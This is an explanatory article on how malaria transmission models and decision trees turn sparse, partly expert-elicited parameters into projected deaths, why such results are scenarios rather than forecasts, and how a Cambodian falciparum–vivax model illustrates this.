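# Malaria Model Results as Scenarios Rather Than Forecasts: Expert-Elicited Parameters, Sparse Evidence and Projected Deaths

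## How a malaria model arrives at a number of deaths

Malaria, an infectious disease spread by certain mosquitoes, killed an estimated 634,000 people in 2025, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) release carried by allAfrica (2026). Mathematical models of malaria turn assumptions about parasites, mosquitoes, people and medicines into numbers of cases and deaths. Researchers use them to compare policies, such as where to send bed nets, and to estimate how many deaths a change like drug resistance would cause. Modellers often add that their counts are not forecasts, meaning statements of what will probably happen. Readers need to know how the counts are produced to judge that warning. A projected death count comes from a long calculation in which some numbers are based on thousands of surveys and others on a few patients or specialists' opinion.

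### Two parasites and a mosquito

Parasites of the genus *Plasmodium* cause malaria, and female *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry them from person to person. Five species infect humans, and WHO's *Malaria* (2025) identifies two of them as the greatest threat. *Plasmodium falciparum* is the deadliest and the most common in Africa. Fever usually starts 10 to 15 days after the bite, and without treatment the illness can become severe and kill within 24 hours. *Plasmodium vivax* is the dominant species in most countries outside sub-Saharan Africa.

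*P. vivax* complicates calculations because some of its parasites stay dormant in the liver, as hypnozoites, and become active weeks or months later, causing a relapse with no new bite. *A model for malaria treatment evaluation in the presence of multiple species* (Walker, Hickson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that relapses produce over 80% of vivax cases in the Greater Mekong region of Southeast Asia. Most malaria drugs clear parasites only from the blood. Primaquine is the one widely used drug that also kills hypnozoites, and combining it with a blood-stage drug is called "radical cure". In a Papua New Guinea cohort described in *Plasmodium vivax in the Era of the Shrinking P. falciparum Map*, children given radical cure had 90% less vivax infection after a year than those given placebo.

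A vivax model therefore has to track old infections as well as new bites. In simulations by Schmit, Topazian and colleagues, in *Modeling resource allocation strategies for insecticide-treated bed nets to achieve malaria eradication*, bed nets reduced falciparum illness by a larger proportion than vivax illness where people received the same number of infectious bites.

### From a bite to a death

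The falciparum model in *The potential for burden reduction and local elimination* (Griffin, Bhatt and colleagues, 2016) is a convenient example because the paper's supplement gives the origin of nearly every parameter. A parameter is a number that modellers put into the model, such as the chance that an infection causes fever.

The calculation starts with infectious bites per person, which depend on how many mosquitoes there are, how often they bite humans and how long they live. Age matters a great deal here, since a mosquito that picks up the parasite cannot pass it on for about 10 days. If mosquitoes die at a rate μ per day, the share that survives this wait is

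exp(−10 μ).

If mosquitoes die at a rate of 0.10 per day, for example, 37% survive for 10 days. At 0.12 per day, only 30% do, and the survivors have less time left to bite.

Griffin and colleagues estimated the density of mosquitoes in each province by calibration rather than entering a measured value. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches observed data. For each province they ran the model over 50 simulated years up to 2010, repeating the run with different capacities of the environment to support mosquito larvae until the simulated share of infected children aged 2 to 10 equalled the share on a published map. The map drew on 22,212 surveys of infection, so this step has good support by the standards of the field. Outside Africa, and in four African countries, they made a further adjustment so that the number of cases in 2010 matched WHO's estimate, which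 means that agreement with that estimate does not test the model for those countries.

The model next calculates new infections per person by multiplying infectious bites per person by the chance that one such bite infects, which falls as people build up immunity. Bed nets act at this stage. The figures for nets come from experiments in specially built huts and include a 53% probability that the net kills a mosquito trying to feed.

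Not every infection makes a person ill. Walker and colleagues assume a 95% chance of symptoms at a first falciparum infection and 50% at a reinfection or relapse. Griffin and colleagues let the chance decline gradually with past exposure, using a curve they fitted to field data. Data on illness are much scarcer than surveys of infection, because someone has to visit a community repeatedly to record fevers. Cameron, Battle and colleagues (2015), in *Defining the relationship between infection prevalence and clinical incidence*, found 24 studies from sub-Saharan Africa that met their criteria, covering 30 sites.

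The model then divides sick people into treated and untreated. Most of the figures for treatment coverage in Africa come from household surveys. In the scenario (a stated set of assumptions about the future) where Griffin and colleagues held malaria control at its recent level, median treatment coverage was 36%. They assumed that the standard drugs, artemisinin-based combinations, clear 95% of infections. For countries outside Africa, they had reports only from public clinics and assumed that private-sector coverage was half as high.

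Evidence on severe illness and death is sparse. A study in Tanzania found that 6.5% of patients in hospital with severe malaria died. But many patients never reach a hospital, and to account for them Griffin and colleagues worked backwards from total deaths, which they took from verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives about the final illness. The best fit put malaria deaths at 0.215 times the number of severe cases in hospital.

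The factor implies 21.5 deaths for every 100 severe cases in hospital. Of these deaths, 6.5 occur in hospital and 15 outside it. Estimating how many severe cases led to those 15 deaths requires the fatality rate of severe malaria without hospital care, which no study can ethically measure by withholding treatment. Griffin and colleagues used 60%, which came from a survey of malaria specialists by Lubell, Staedke and colleagues (2011), *Likely Health Outcomes for Untreated Acute Febrile Illness in the Tropics*. Dividing 15 by 0.6 gives 25 severe cases outside hospital.

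The opinion-based figure does not change the number of deaths here, because the verbal autopsies fix the total. Had Griffin and colleagues chosen 30%, the model would contain 50 severe cases outside hospital but still 15 deaths. The number of deaths therefore depends on those autopsies, which researchers collected in the late 1980s and 1990s. They cover only children under five, yet the model applies the factor of 0.215 to all ages.

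One more parameter had no data behind it at all: the share of malaria deaths that prompt treatment of ordinary cases prevents. Write θ for that share. When treatment coverage goes from f₀ to f₁, the model multiplies deaths by

(1 − θ f₁) / (1 − θ f₀).

If coverage rises from 36% to 80%, deaths do not change when θ is 0 and fall by 69% when θ is 1. Griffin and colleagues wrote that no reliable data existed for θ and drew its value at random between 0 and 1. Trials do inform other parts of the treatment calculation. For example, injectable artesunate lowered deaths from severe malaria by 23% in children under five and by 35% in older patients, compared with the older drug quinine.

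### Transmission models and decision trees

In the transmission model just described, people move between states (susceptible, ill, infected without symptoms, or temporarily protected by a drug), and those who carry parasites infect mosquitoes, which then infect other people. Today's infections therefore help determine next month's. Some transmission models use equations for whole groups, while others simulate people one by one, as Walker and colleagues do for both parasites at once.

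Because of this feedback, a model's results differ from what simple multiplication would give. A bed net protects neighbours as well as its user, and Schmit and colleagues found that the same increase in net use cut illness by a larger proportion where transmission was low than where it was intense. Feedback can also work against control. When Griffin and colleagues held malaria control at its 2013 level in their model, cases and deaths rose slightly. Children who get fewer mosquito bites acquire immunity more slowly, so some of the illness moves to older ages.

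A decision tree leaves all this out. It starts from a fixed number of cases and multiplies it by the probability of each thing that can happen next. *Artemisinin resistance* (Lubell, Dondorp and colleagues, 2014) used one to compare a scenario where 5% of artemisinin-based treatments fail with one where 30% fail and hospitals have gone back to quinine. The example below follows failed treatments through the tree for a million treated patients in a high-transmission part of Africa. The 60% who reach hospital is an illustrative value within the paper's 40–90% range. The other percentages come from the paper.

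| Step | Drugs work | Drugs fail widely |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Treatment fails (5% or 30%) | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Illness becomes severe (2%) | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Patient reaches hospital (60%) | 600 | 3,600 |
| Deaths in hospital (8.5% or 10.9%) | 51 | 392 |
| Deaths without hospital care (50%) | 200 | 1,200 |
| All deaths | 251 | 1,592 |

The difference is about 1,340 deaths per million patients. Lubell and colleagues estimated 116,000 additional deaths a year across all malaria-endemic countries, including the effect of quinine on other severe cases. Anyone can check such a calculation by hand, which is an advantage. But it uses the same number of patients in both scenarios, although people whose treatment fails may go on infecting mosquitoes. The *WHO guide on the economic evaluation of influenza vaccination* accepts decision trees where an intervention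 is unlikely to change transmission much, but notes that they cannot predict herd protection or represent time explicitly.

*Assessing the potential impact of artemisinin and partner drug resistance* (Slater, Griffin and colleagues, 2016) instead uses a transmission model to examine resistance under five scenarios for Africa. In one of the worse scenarios, according to the review *Understanding the global rise of artemisinin resistance*, resistance adds around 16 million cases a year, a rise of about 7%. This figure does not conflict with the 116,000 deaths, because it counts extra cases in Africa rather than extra deaths worldwide and rests on different assumptions about how often drugs fail.

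### Four sources of uncertainty

Modellers commonly separate the uncertainty in a model's output into three sources, which are chance, parameter values and model structure. *Population-level impact of mass drug administration against schistosomiasis* does this for a disease caused by worms. A projection also depends on the scenario, which is a fourth source of uncertainty.

A simulation in which chance determines who gets bitten gives a slightly different result each time. Walker and colleagues ran each of their scenarios 50 times, in a population of 100,000, and plotted the lowest and highest results around the median. The bands between them were narrow, and chance made little difference until infections had become rare.

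Parameter values can affect the number of deaths far more. The table above assumes that 2% of failed treatments lead to severe malaria, a figure that comes mainly from a Cambodian drug study in which 3 of 159 patients became severely ill. When Lubell and colleagues varied this percentage between 0.5% and 5%, the additional deaths ranged from 25,000 to over 300,000. If resistance adds roughly 7% to cases, as in the transmission model, the missing feedback is probably a smaller problem for the decision tree than this percentage.

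Doubt about structure remains even when modellers agree on the data. Cameron and colleagues calibrated three transmission models, one of them a version of Griffin's, to the same 30 sites. In all three, the burden shifted from adults to children as transmission rose, but the models differed in how quickly illness in young children increased with the prevalence of infection, largely because immunity develops and fades differently in each. Further calibration would not necessarily remove this difference. *Correcting Structural Bias in Dynamical Models of Infectious Disease* uses the term "structural bias" for a systematic error that remains after calibration.

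The scenario is chosen outside the model and is often a policy decision. Using one model and the same intermediate budget for bed nets, Schmit and colleagues projected 77 million cases a year worldwide if donors allocated the money to minimise cases, 150 million if they allocated it in proportion to past disease burden, and 245 million if they funded low-transmission countries first. Better data on mosquitoes would not narrow that range, because it reflects what donors might decide.

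A published interval rarely covers all four sources of uncertainty. The bands in Walker and colleagues' graphs show only chance variation at one fixed set of parameters, and they warn that including parameter uncertainty would "substantively widen these bounds". In the seasonal-malaria comparison in *malariasimple*, a paper describing a software package for fast simulation, most of the spread came from parameters and little from chance. Griffin and colleagues drew 50 sets of parameters, repeated the calibration for each, and ran every scenario with all 50. Their intervals therefore include parameter uncertainty and some chance variation, but each applies to one model structure and one scenario. Cameron and colleagues also included differences in structure by pooling their three models, and put the margin of error in total cases at roughly 33%. One study's band may therefore be narrower than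 another's simply because it includes fewer sources of uncertainty.

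## Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Whether a published interval should cover uncertainty about the scenario depends on what the modellers claim. Leaving out a possible funding cut is a mistake if they claim to know what will probably happen, but not if they claim only to know what would follow from steady funding. Epidemiologists and climate scientists call the first kind of claim a forecast and the second a projection, and a modeller who writes "this is not a forecast" assumes that readers know the difference.

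### Definitions

Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, describe forecasts as "unconditional predictions about the future" and scenario projections as conditional, stating what would happen if certain conditions held. Every forecast also rests on assumptions, as Runge and colleagues admit, but forecasters and scenario modellers handle doubt about those assumptions differently. A forecaster who does not know whether a bed-net campaign will go ahead has to widen the forecast to allow for both possibilities. A scenario modeller runs the model once with the campaign and once without it, reports both results, and usually does not say how likely the campaign is.

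A projection, then, is the model's output for one scenario. It can come with probabilities of its own, but they apply only if the scenario comes true. Write Y for the number of cases in some future year and s for a scenario. A projection gives P(Y | s), the probability of each number of cases given that scenario. A forecast gives P(Y), and the two are related by

P(Y) = Σₛ P(s) × P(Y | s).

Turning projections into a forecast therefore requires the probabilities P(s), which most scenario studies leave out. Schmit and colleagues modelled three ways of dividing a bed-net budget, which led to 77, 150 and 245 million cases a year. Suppose an observer thinks donors will choose these options with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The observer's average forecast is then 164 million cases a year, with a standard deviation of about 60 million. Even if all three projections are exactly right, that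 spread remains because the observer does not know what donors will do.

According to Runge and colleagues, scenarios can be turned into a forecast in this way only if together they represent the full uncertainty about the influential parameters and someone specifies how likely each one is. A forecaster can then revise these probabilities as evidence comes in. Runge and colleagues therefore regard the line between forecasts and projections as less sharp than epidemiologists usually draw it.

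Climate science uses similar terms, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defined in the glossary to its 2021 report. A climate prediction or forecast is an attempt to estimate "the actual evolution of the climate in the future", starting from a particular state of the climate system. A climate projection is the simulated response to a scenario of future emissions or concentrations of greenhouse gases, and depends on assumptions "that may or may not be realized". A scenario is a "plausible description of how the future may develop", based on mutually consistent assumptions. The IPCC adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts.

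Next month's weather depends heavily on the starting state of the atmosphere and oceans, while the climate of 2100 depends far more on emissions between now and then. Similarly, the number of malaria cases next month depends mostly on who carries parasites now and how much rain has fallen, while the number in twenty years depends mostly on what people do in the meantime.

Climate researchers have long organised their work around common scenarios. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which many groups run their climate models on the same inputs, has gone through six phases. Runge and colleagues note that nobody estimated the likelihood of the scenarios behind the project's latest projections. Scenario modelling became widespread in epidemiology over roughly the past two decades, with studies of avian influenza in 2005, Ebola in 2014 and then many more of COVID-19. Runge and colleagues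 found that the fields that use scenarios still have no common vocabulary.

Usage differs even within the IPCC. Its poster *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking* states that scenarios are not predictions, forecasts or projections. This fits the 2021 glossary if a projection is what a model calculates from a scenario, but a reader who sees only that sentence could easily conclude that the IPCC makes no projections. Malaria researchers use the word "forecast" loosely. *Advancing Early Warning Systems for Malaria* (Mategula, Gichuki and colleagues, 2025), a review of 30 studies, includes one by Panzi and colleagues that forecast cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2020 to 2030. Ten years is a long time to extrapolate from past case numbers, since net campaigns, drugs and budgets can all change. How modellers handled their assumptions is a better guide to the kind of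 result they produced than the word in the title.

### Two reasons for saying "not a forecast"

A modeller may say that a result is not a forecast because it depends on a choice that nobody has made yet, as with the three bed-net allocations. Runge and colleagues call such factors interventions, which a decision maker at least partly controls, and distinguish them from uncertainties, which nobody controls, such as the arrival of a new virus variant.

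The same factor can be a decision for one reader and an uncertainty for another. Runge and colleagues give the example of a vaccine recommendation, which is a decision for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and an uncertainty for a hospital. Next year's budget for bed nets is likewise a decision for a donor and an uncertainty for a clinic that has to order medicines. The clinic may well want a single forecast that weights the possible budgets by their probability. The donor needs a separate projection for each budget, because knowing which one it will probably choose does not help it decide.

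A modeller may also decline to call results a forecast because the model's parameters are too poorly known. Lubell and colleagues' wide range for deaths from drug resistance came from one such parameter, the share of failed treatments that lead to severe malaria. Data on more patients would narrow that range, but a donor's decision would not. A team modelling malaria in Cambodia said its results should not be read as a forecast, and weak parameters can prompt such a warning even where the policy is certain.

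Some projections depend both on choices not yet made and on poorly measured inputs. Griffin and colleagues' projections of deaths under wider treatment coverage, for example, depend on governments' funding and on the unmeasured share of deaths that prompt treatment prevents. A comparison of next season's cases with and without a net distribution, in a district with good surveys, involves an open choice but fairly well-measured inputs. In a country that has already committed its budget but records few of its malaria deaths, the choice would be settled but the inputs poorly measured. A projection of cases in a district over the next three months, with the nets hung and the clinics open, may have neither problem, in which case calling it a forecast is reasonable.

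Once donors announce how they will divide the money, for example, the projection for that division comes closer to being a forecast, even though the model has not changed. Waiting does not, by itself, reduce the uncertainty from a poorly known parameter.

A forecast can give a very wide range of outcomes, provided that the forecaster is willing to defend the probabilities. Weak data on severe malaria therefore prevent a forecast only if nobody can defend a probability distribution for the missing numbers.

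Drug resistance does not fit neatly into either group. The 30% failure rate in Lubell and colleagues' scenario is a possible future event to which they attached no probability. It is not simply a choice, since parasites evolve in ways no ministry controls, nor is it a badly measured fact about the present. Someone who studies the spread of resistance could try to estimate the probability, which would be a step towards a forecast under Runge and colleagues' conditions. The results would still depend on the weak figure for severe illness.

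### Business as usual, worst cases and expected scenarios

A "business as usual" run assumes that current policies and recent trends continue. It is easy to mistake for a forecast because the name suggests what most people would expect to happen. The IPCC (2014) described baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions" that show what emissions would be without further policy effort, and said they were not predictions. The phrase "business as usual" had become less common by 2021, according to the IPCC's glossary. Under the definitions above, such a run is a projection. It provides a baseline for measuring the effect of a new policy, even if nobody expects current policies to continue.

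"Business as usual" is an odd name for constant malaria policy, because nets wear out and keeping coverage at the same level takes repeated decisions to fund new ones. Griffin and colleagues' model run with malaria control held at its 2013 level projected what would happen if that effort were sustained. It did not predict whether governments and donors would sustain it.

Worst cases raise a different problem, because they often come with a range that looks like a prediction interval. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) gives an example from whaling. To set quotas for Inuit hunting of bowhead whales, the International Whaling Commission needs the replacement yield, which is the largest number of whales that hunters can take in a year without shrinking the population. Until 1991, scientists ran a population model with "central", "high" and "low" values of its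 inputs and treated the range of results as a rough prediction interval. That year the Commission's Scientific Committee rejected the method as statistically invalid. The range had no probabilistic interpretation, so a quota at its lower end could be riskier than it seemed.

Scenarios labelled "worst case" can have very different probabilities. Suppose a modeller sets three independent parameters to bad values, each of which has a 5% chance of being exceeded. The chance that all three turn out at least that bad is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if only one of the three has much influence on deaths, the real number will exceed the "worst case" about once in 20 times. The modeller cannot say which situation applies without working out the probabilities.

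Raftery and his co-workers replaced the old ranges with a probability distribution for the yield that accounted for all the substantial known uncertainties in the inputs. The Committee recommended the 5th percentile of the distribution as a cautious limit, and the Commission set its quota slightly below that. Over the next ten years the hunt continued and the whale population grew. This gives some support to the idea that a model with uncertain inputs can yield a usable forecast, though this was a simple model of births and deaths.

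A worst-case scenario can be useful even without an estimate of its probability. Runge and colleagues describe scenarios that explore plausible extremes, so that planners can prepare for surprises and think of new responses. A ministry might ask whether its hospitals could cope with a doubling of severe malaria without first deciding how likely that is. But it should not use the answer to rank this danger against others, because that requires estimates of how likely they are.

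A projection is hardest to distinguish from a forecast when everyone expects its scenario to come true. According to a World Bank climate glossary, a projection becomes a prediction once someone brands it "most likely". People do use such results this way, but the projection for the most likely scenario can differ from the average forecast. Suppose a country has a 90% chance of keeping its malaria programme, and a model projects 1,000 deaths if the country keeps it and 3,000 if it doesn't. The projection for the most likely scenario is 1,000 deaths, but the average forecast is 1,200, and the projection leaves out the one-in-ten chance of 3,000.

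As the probability of the expected scenario approaches 100%, the difference between a projection and a forecast disappears, provided the projection's own interval is well calibrated. With five scenarios, though, the most likely one might have a probability of only 30%. The World Bank's rule therefore works when the expected conditions are nearly certain to hold, but not when they are only more likely than the alternatives. Conditions are most often nearly certain over short periods, because a country's drugs, nets and clinics will usually be much the same in three months as they are now.

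### Malaria forecasts a few months ahead

Several groups do forecast malaria, mostly to give health workers early warning. Evans, Ihantamalala and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the resolution of malaria early warning systems*, built a system for Ifanadiana, a rural district of about 200,000 people in south-eastern Madagascar. They designed it to predict cases up to three months ahead in each of 195 communities of around a thousand people. Most systems forecast for whole regions or countries, which is of limited help to the head of a clinic.

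They digitised paper registers from the district's clinics for 2017 to 2020 and assigned each confirmed case to the patient's home community. They adjusted the counts for places where sick people seldom reach a clinic, since remote villages would otherwise look healthier than they are. They then added rainfall, temperature and satellite images showing vegetation and standing water, some at a resolution of 10 metres, fine enough to follow individual rice fields. Conditions in the rice fields and the presence of standing water were strongly associated with malaria.

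Evans and colleagues measured the model's skill by cross-validation, fitting it to part of the data and testing it on the rest. It performed nearly five times as well as a null model, a bare benchmark. They also converted predicted cases into the tests and medicines each clinic would need. When applied to past orders, this method improved on the existing way of working out stock by over 50%. Both results come from records that already existed when they built the model. They are good evidence that the environmental data help predict later cases, but weaker evidence of how the system performs when clinics use it to place orders.

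A model's close fit to data can easily be mistaken for forecasting skill. In *Bayesian Inference of Nonlinear Malaria Dynamics in Ghana*, Ansah-Narh, Afrane and Tandoh (2026) used hospital admissions from 2014 to 2023 to forecast admissions for 2024 to 2026. They expected annual admissions to rise from about 137,000 to 149,000 among children under five, and from about 348,000 to 375,000 among children aged five to nine. The model's R², which measures how closely a curve follows the data, was above 0.995 for both age groups.

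But that figure describes the ten years used to fit the curve, with the monthly records added up into annual totals. A cubic curve alone has four adjustable coefficients, and the model adds a fading oscillation to it, so a close fit to ten points is not surprising. The curve also contains nothing about nets, drugs or funding. The forecast's probabilities reflect uncertainty about the shape of the curve and would not allow for a sudden change in Ghana's malaria programme. The result is intended as a forecast, but it leaves out some of the relevant uncertainty. Anyone with Ghana's admission records for the forecast years can check it, which is a great strength. *Hybrid Probabilistic Forecasting of Under-Five Malaria Admissions in Ghana* (2026) keeps the monthly figures and combines a method that learns the seasonal pattern with one that gives a probability distribution for each future month.

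Mategula and colleagues found 30 forecasting studies of uneven quality, published between 2012 and early 2024. Only seven reported the uncertainty of their predictions. Health officials need to know it, because a forecast of 500 cases calls for different preparations if the plausible range is 450 to 550 than if it is 100 to 2,000. The studies had no common standard for evaluation, which makes their forecasting skill hard to compare. Mategula and colleagues also describe a trade-off between reliability and timing. Some systems give fairly reliable warnings too late for anyone to act, and others give earlier warnings that are less reliable.

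Weather forecasts can lengthen the warning of malaria, because a system that relies on rain that has already fallen can look ahead only as far as the delay between rain and illness. *A weather-driven model of malaria transmission* (2004) describes seasonal climate forecasts with lead times of up to six months. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, forecasters run a climate model many times and estimate probabilities from the spread of the results. *Towards seasonal forecasting of malaria in India* uses a system of this type, with 15 seven-month runs from the start of each month. The researchers could examine it over the years 1981 to 2010 using hindcasts, which are forecasts made for past dates as though the outcome were still unknown.

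A long lead time is of little use if the climate forecast is poor. *Climate drivers of vector-borne diseases in Africa* reports that, averaged over the year, seasonal temperature and rainfall forecasts across the continent had poor skill even half a month ahead. Skill was better in particular places and seasons. For example, temperature forecasts for southern Africa were good from December to February, the main rainy season there.

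Malaria records are often too short to show whether a model can forecast epidemics. *Climate prediction of El Niño malaria epidemics in north-west Tanzania* compared 63 climate-model runs with local temperature and malaria, but had too few years of data to calculate skill scores. The middle half of the runs all correctly gave above-average maximum temperatures at the time of a 1998 epidemic. However, unusual rainfall was the main cause of that epidemic, so this is weak evidence that the method could have predicted it.

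The most convincing test of a forecasting model is to issue forecasts in real conditions and compare them with what happens, but this is rarely done. An example from another mosquito-borne disease is D-MOSS, a dengue forecasting system that has operated in all 63 provinces of Vietnam since June 2019. In *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam*, Campbell, Colón-González and colleagues (2026) assessed both its statistical accuracy and its usefulness for particular decisions, and wrote that very few dengue systems had been evaluated this way.

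### Why months are easier than decades

Malaria can be anticipated to some extent. Because the parasite needs time to develop in the mosquito and again in the person before fever starts, most new falciparum fevers over the next three weeks or so will come from people and mosquitoes that already carry it. Rain affects cases after a longer delay, because larvae must grow in the pools it creates before there are more adult mosquitoes to infect. In Botswana, according to *Climate-proofing a malaria eradication strategy* (Nissan, Ukawuba and Thomson, 2021), differences in December-to-February rainfall accounted for more than two-thirds of the year-to-year variation in malaria between January and May. The relationship was not linear, and extreme rain may have reduced malaria by washing out breeding sites.

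Nissan and colleagues conclude that climate-driven malaria models have predicted transmission well weeks to months ahead, but that climate projections cannot accurately predict effects on malaria over the medium or long term, especially in a particular locality. Part of the difficulty is that, over the past century, the long-term trend explains less than 10% of the variation in annual rainfall almost everywhere, and natural fluctuations explain the rest. Comparing two short periods can even give the wrong direction of change. Global rainfall has risen slightly since 1900, yet comparing 1900–1910 with 1980–1990 suggests that the world became drier.

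Better models would not remove this limit entirely. According to the IPCC's glossary, the predictability of a non-linear, chaotic system may be limited even with arbitrarily accurate models and observations. The system's statistics can still respond predictably to outside changes, such as changes in greenhouse gas concentrations, so climate scientists can project average warming for 2100 without forecasting the weather on any day of that year. But a malaria model needs rainfall and temperature for particular places and seasons, which a world average doesn't provide.

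Human behaviour also makes long-range forecasting difficult. Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting*, point out that although people often compare epidemic forecasting to weather forecasting, the two differ because human behaviour affects how a disease spreads. Most of the behaviour that matters over three months is already under way, but over thirty years a country may change the drugs it uses, drain its marshes, go to war or become rich. Climate change may itself affect incomes and health services. Nissan and colleagues describe these indirect effects as largely unpredictable, so modellers leave them out. The resulting long-range climate studies are therefore projections, even when their inputs are excellent.

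The first global campaign to eradicate malaria suggests how much the omitted factors can matter. In 1969 the World Health Assembly, which governs WHO, considered why the campaign had failed. Its resolution, quoted by Nissan and colleagues, blamed socio-economic, financial, administrative and operational factors, along with inadequate basic health services.

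## A Cambodian model whose authors rule out reading it as a forecast

In 2022 Walker and colleagues posted a preprint describing a model of falciparum and vivax malaria in a "Cambodia-like" population. They ran it from 2021 to 2030, the year by which the countries of the Greater Mekong region hope to eliminate malaria. Two of the researchers worked at Cambodia's national malaria centre, and the model addressed the practical question of how many patients should receive radical cure, the treatment that also clears dormant vivax parasites from the liver. The preprint shows infections and deaths under six combinations of policies. Walker and colleagues ask readers not to take these results as forecasts, and they kept that request when *Epidemics* published the paper in 2023.

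### Two parasites in 100,000 people

The model follows 100,000 simulated people. Each has a status for each parasite: susceptible, ill, infected without symptoms, on blood-stage drugs, on radical cure, or recovered with partial immunity. Vivax has a seventh status, for people who have cleared it from their blood but still carry hypnozoites in the liver. People change status at random, at rates the modellers chose. Walker and colleagues modelled the mosquitoes as groups (uninfected, incubating, infectious), using equations, and allowed a single bite to transmit both parasites.

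Competing rates determine who gets treated. In the preprint's supplement, people ill with falciparum receive treatment at a rate of 0.15 per day, while untreated symptoms end at a rate of about 0.07 per day, or after 14 days on average. The share who receive treatment before their symptoms end is

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.07) ≈ 0.68.

The 0.15 is the product of two assumed numbers, 0.5 for how quickly people seek care and 0.3 for how available it is. The supplement labels the 0.3 a "treatment coverage level", so a reader could easily think 30% of patients get treatment, but in the model about two-thirds do.

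Most malaria models treat falciparum and vivax as independent, but mixed infections made up 16.6% of malaria infections in Cambodia in 2019. This model includes several interactions between the two species. Blood-stage drugs given for one also act on the other. The modellers assume that half the time, a clinic notices only the falciparum in a mixed infection and leaves the dormant vivax parasites (hypnozoites) untreated. Recovery from falciparum also seems to wake these dormant parasites, so the model multiplies the relapse rate by 3.5, which shortens the average wait for a relapse from 45 days to 13. An earlier Asia-Pacific model by Silal and co-workers included similar interactions but no chance events, which matter when only a few infections remain.

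### The treatment policies

Primaquine, the drug in radical cure that kills hypnozoites, can destroy red blood cells in people with an inherited shortage of the enzyme G6PD, so doctors have been cautious with it. In the "current practice" scenario, 16% of detected vivax patients receive radical cure, a share Walker and colleagues took from a study in Cambodia. In "accelerated radical cure", the share rises to 82%. In "unified radical cure", 82% of all patients with detected malaria receive it, whichever species the test shows.

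The 82% comes from a calculation of who could safely take the drug. Pregnant or breastfeeding women and babies under six months, about 4% of the population, cannot. Of the rest, 6% have the enzyme deficiency. The rapid test for it correctly clears 91% of people with normal enzyme levels and wrongly clears 6% of those with the deficiency. The share who can receive the drug is therefore

0.96 × (0.94 × 0.91 + 0.06 × 0.06) ≈ 0.82.

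This is an upper limit because it assumes that health workers test every patient and prescribe the drug to everyone whose test result allows it. In Kampong Speu, a forested province west of Phnom Penh, health workers tested 64% of eligible patients in 2023.

The modellers also ran each policy with mass drug administration. In these campaigns, half the population takes blood-stage drugs over 30 days, whether infected or not, once before and once after the yearly peak. The campaigns exclude primaquine because its risk to healthy people with the enzyme deficiency would outweigh the benefit. The main analysis has 50 runs for each of the six combinations, or 300 simulations in total.

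### Ten simulated years

Accelerated radical cure cut vivax infections by about half in the model. It also slightly raised falciparum infections, even though the policy changes nothing for falciparum patients. Walker and colleagues attribute this rise to mixed infections, which clinics are more likely to detect than single ones. When vivax is less common, fewer people have mixed infections, so more falciparum goes undetected and untreated, an effect that a model of falciparum alone could not capture.

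Unified radical cure led to fewer infections and deaths overall, but none of the treatment policies reduced falciparum prevalence much. Mass drug administration greatly reduced falciparum but had less effect on vivax, because blood-stage drugs do not clear hypnozoites. No combination eliminated malaria within the ten years, although vivax was approaching elimination towards the end where radical cure was widespread. The assumed 50% coverage of mass treatment is well below the 80% that WHO considered necessary in 2015.

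The finding on deaths must account for harm from primaquine, which the modellers estimate adds about five deaths per million people who take it. In a rough calculation using the preprint's values, a million vivax patients receive radical cure instead of blood-stage drugs alone. Hypnozoites then survive in about 217,000 of them rather than 680,000. About 90% of carriers relapse before their hypnozoites die out, a fifth of relapses cause symptoms, and a quarter of people with symptoms go untreated, so radical cure prevents roughly 21,000 untreated illnesses. At a death rate of 0.1%, it prevents about 21 deaths and causes about 5, not counting the effects of second relapses or infections passed on to others.

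The 0.1% is one of the model's expert-informed values, but it lies below the range the supplement gives for it, 0.15% to 20%. With 0.15% the policy would prevent 31 deaths per million patients, and with 20% about 4,200. The upper end looks implausibly high for vivax. Radical cure is still the better policy at every value in the range, but the number of deaths it prevents varies more than a hundredfold.

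### The reasons for the disclaimer

Walker and colleagues say their scenarios "should not be interpreted as forecasts" because some parameter values came from expert elicitation (the structured collection of specialists' judgements) or from limited evidence, and some published estimates vary greatly between studies. They describe the scenarios as "indicative" of how the two infections behave together and of the trends to expect from each policy. An indicative scenario, in this sense, shows the direction and rough size of an effect, but readers should not take its counts literally.

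These reasons concern the parameters rather than the open choice of policy. (Whether weak parameters really do rule out a forecast is a separate question.)

The preprint says its results are not forecasts for Cambodia and similar places, while the journal article says they are not forecasts for the Greater Mekong region. The article also calls the work a "hypothetical simulation study" and replaces the preprint's calendar years with a ten-year period.

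The supplement to the Walker and colleagues preprint gives a source for most parameters. It labels only a few as expert elicitation: the chance that an infectious mosquito infects the person it bites, the chance that an infectious person infects a mosquito, and the risk of death from untreated vivax. The first two also draw on published studies. The supplement labels more parameters "assumed": the availability of treatment, the time people take to seek it, how infectious asymptomatic people are, and the chance that hypnozoites remain after an untreated vivax infection clears.

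Other values come from studies done far from Cambodia. Mosquito lifespan is based on studies in Cameroon and Indonesia, loss of immunity on studies in Tanzania and The Gambia, and the drug failure rate on studies in The Gambia and Kenya. The modellers set the chance that a partly immune person falls ill when reinfected with vivax at 20%. For this they had some Cambodian data and an experiment that gave 66% in a small group of young, healthy Colombian volunteers.

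At least one entry in the supplement does not match its own note. The entry gives the rate at which symptomless infections clear as 0.0167 per day, or an average duration of 60 days, but the note gives an average of 130 days. The difference matters because symptomless carriers can infect mosquitoes for as long as the infection lasts.

The modellers also did not fit the whole model to case records from a real place. They took the starting values mostly from surveys in eastern Cambodia, chiefly in Mondulkiri province, and calibrated a few parameters so that the early part of the simulation roughly matched them. They left a proper statistical fit to later work, partly because the model has so many parameters to estimate together.

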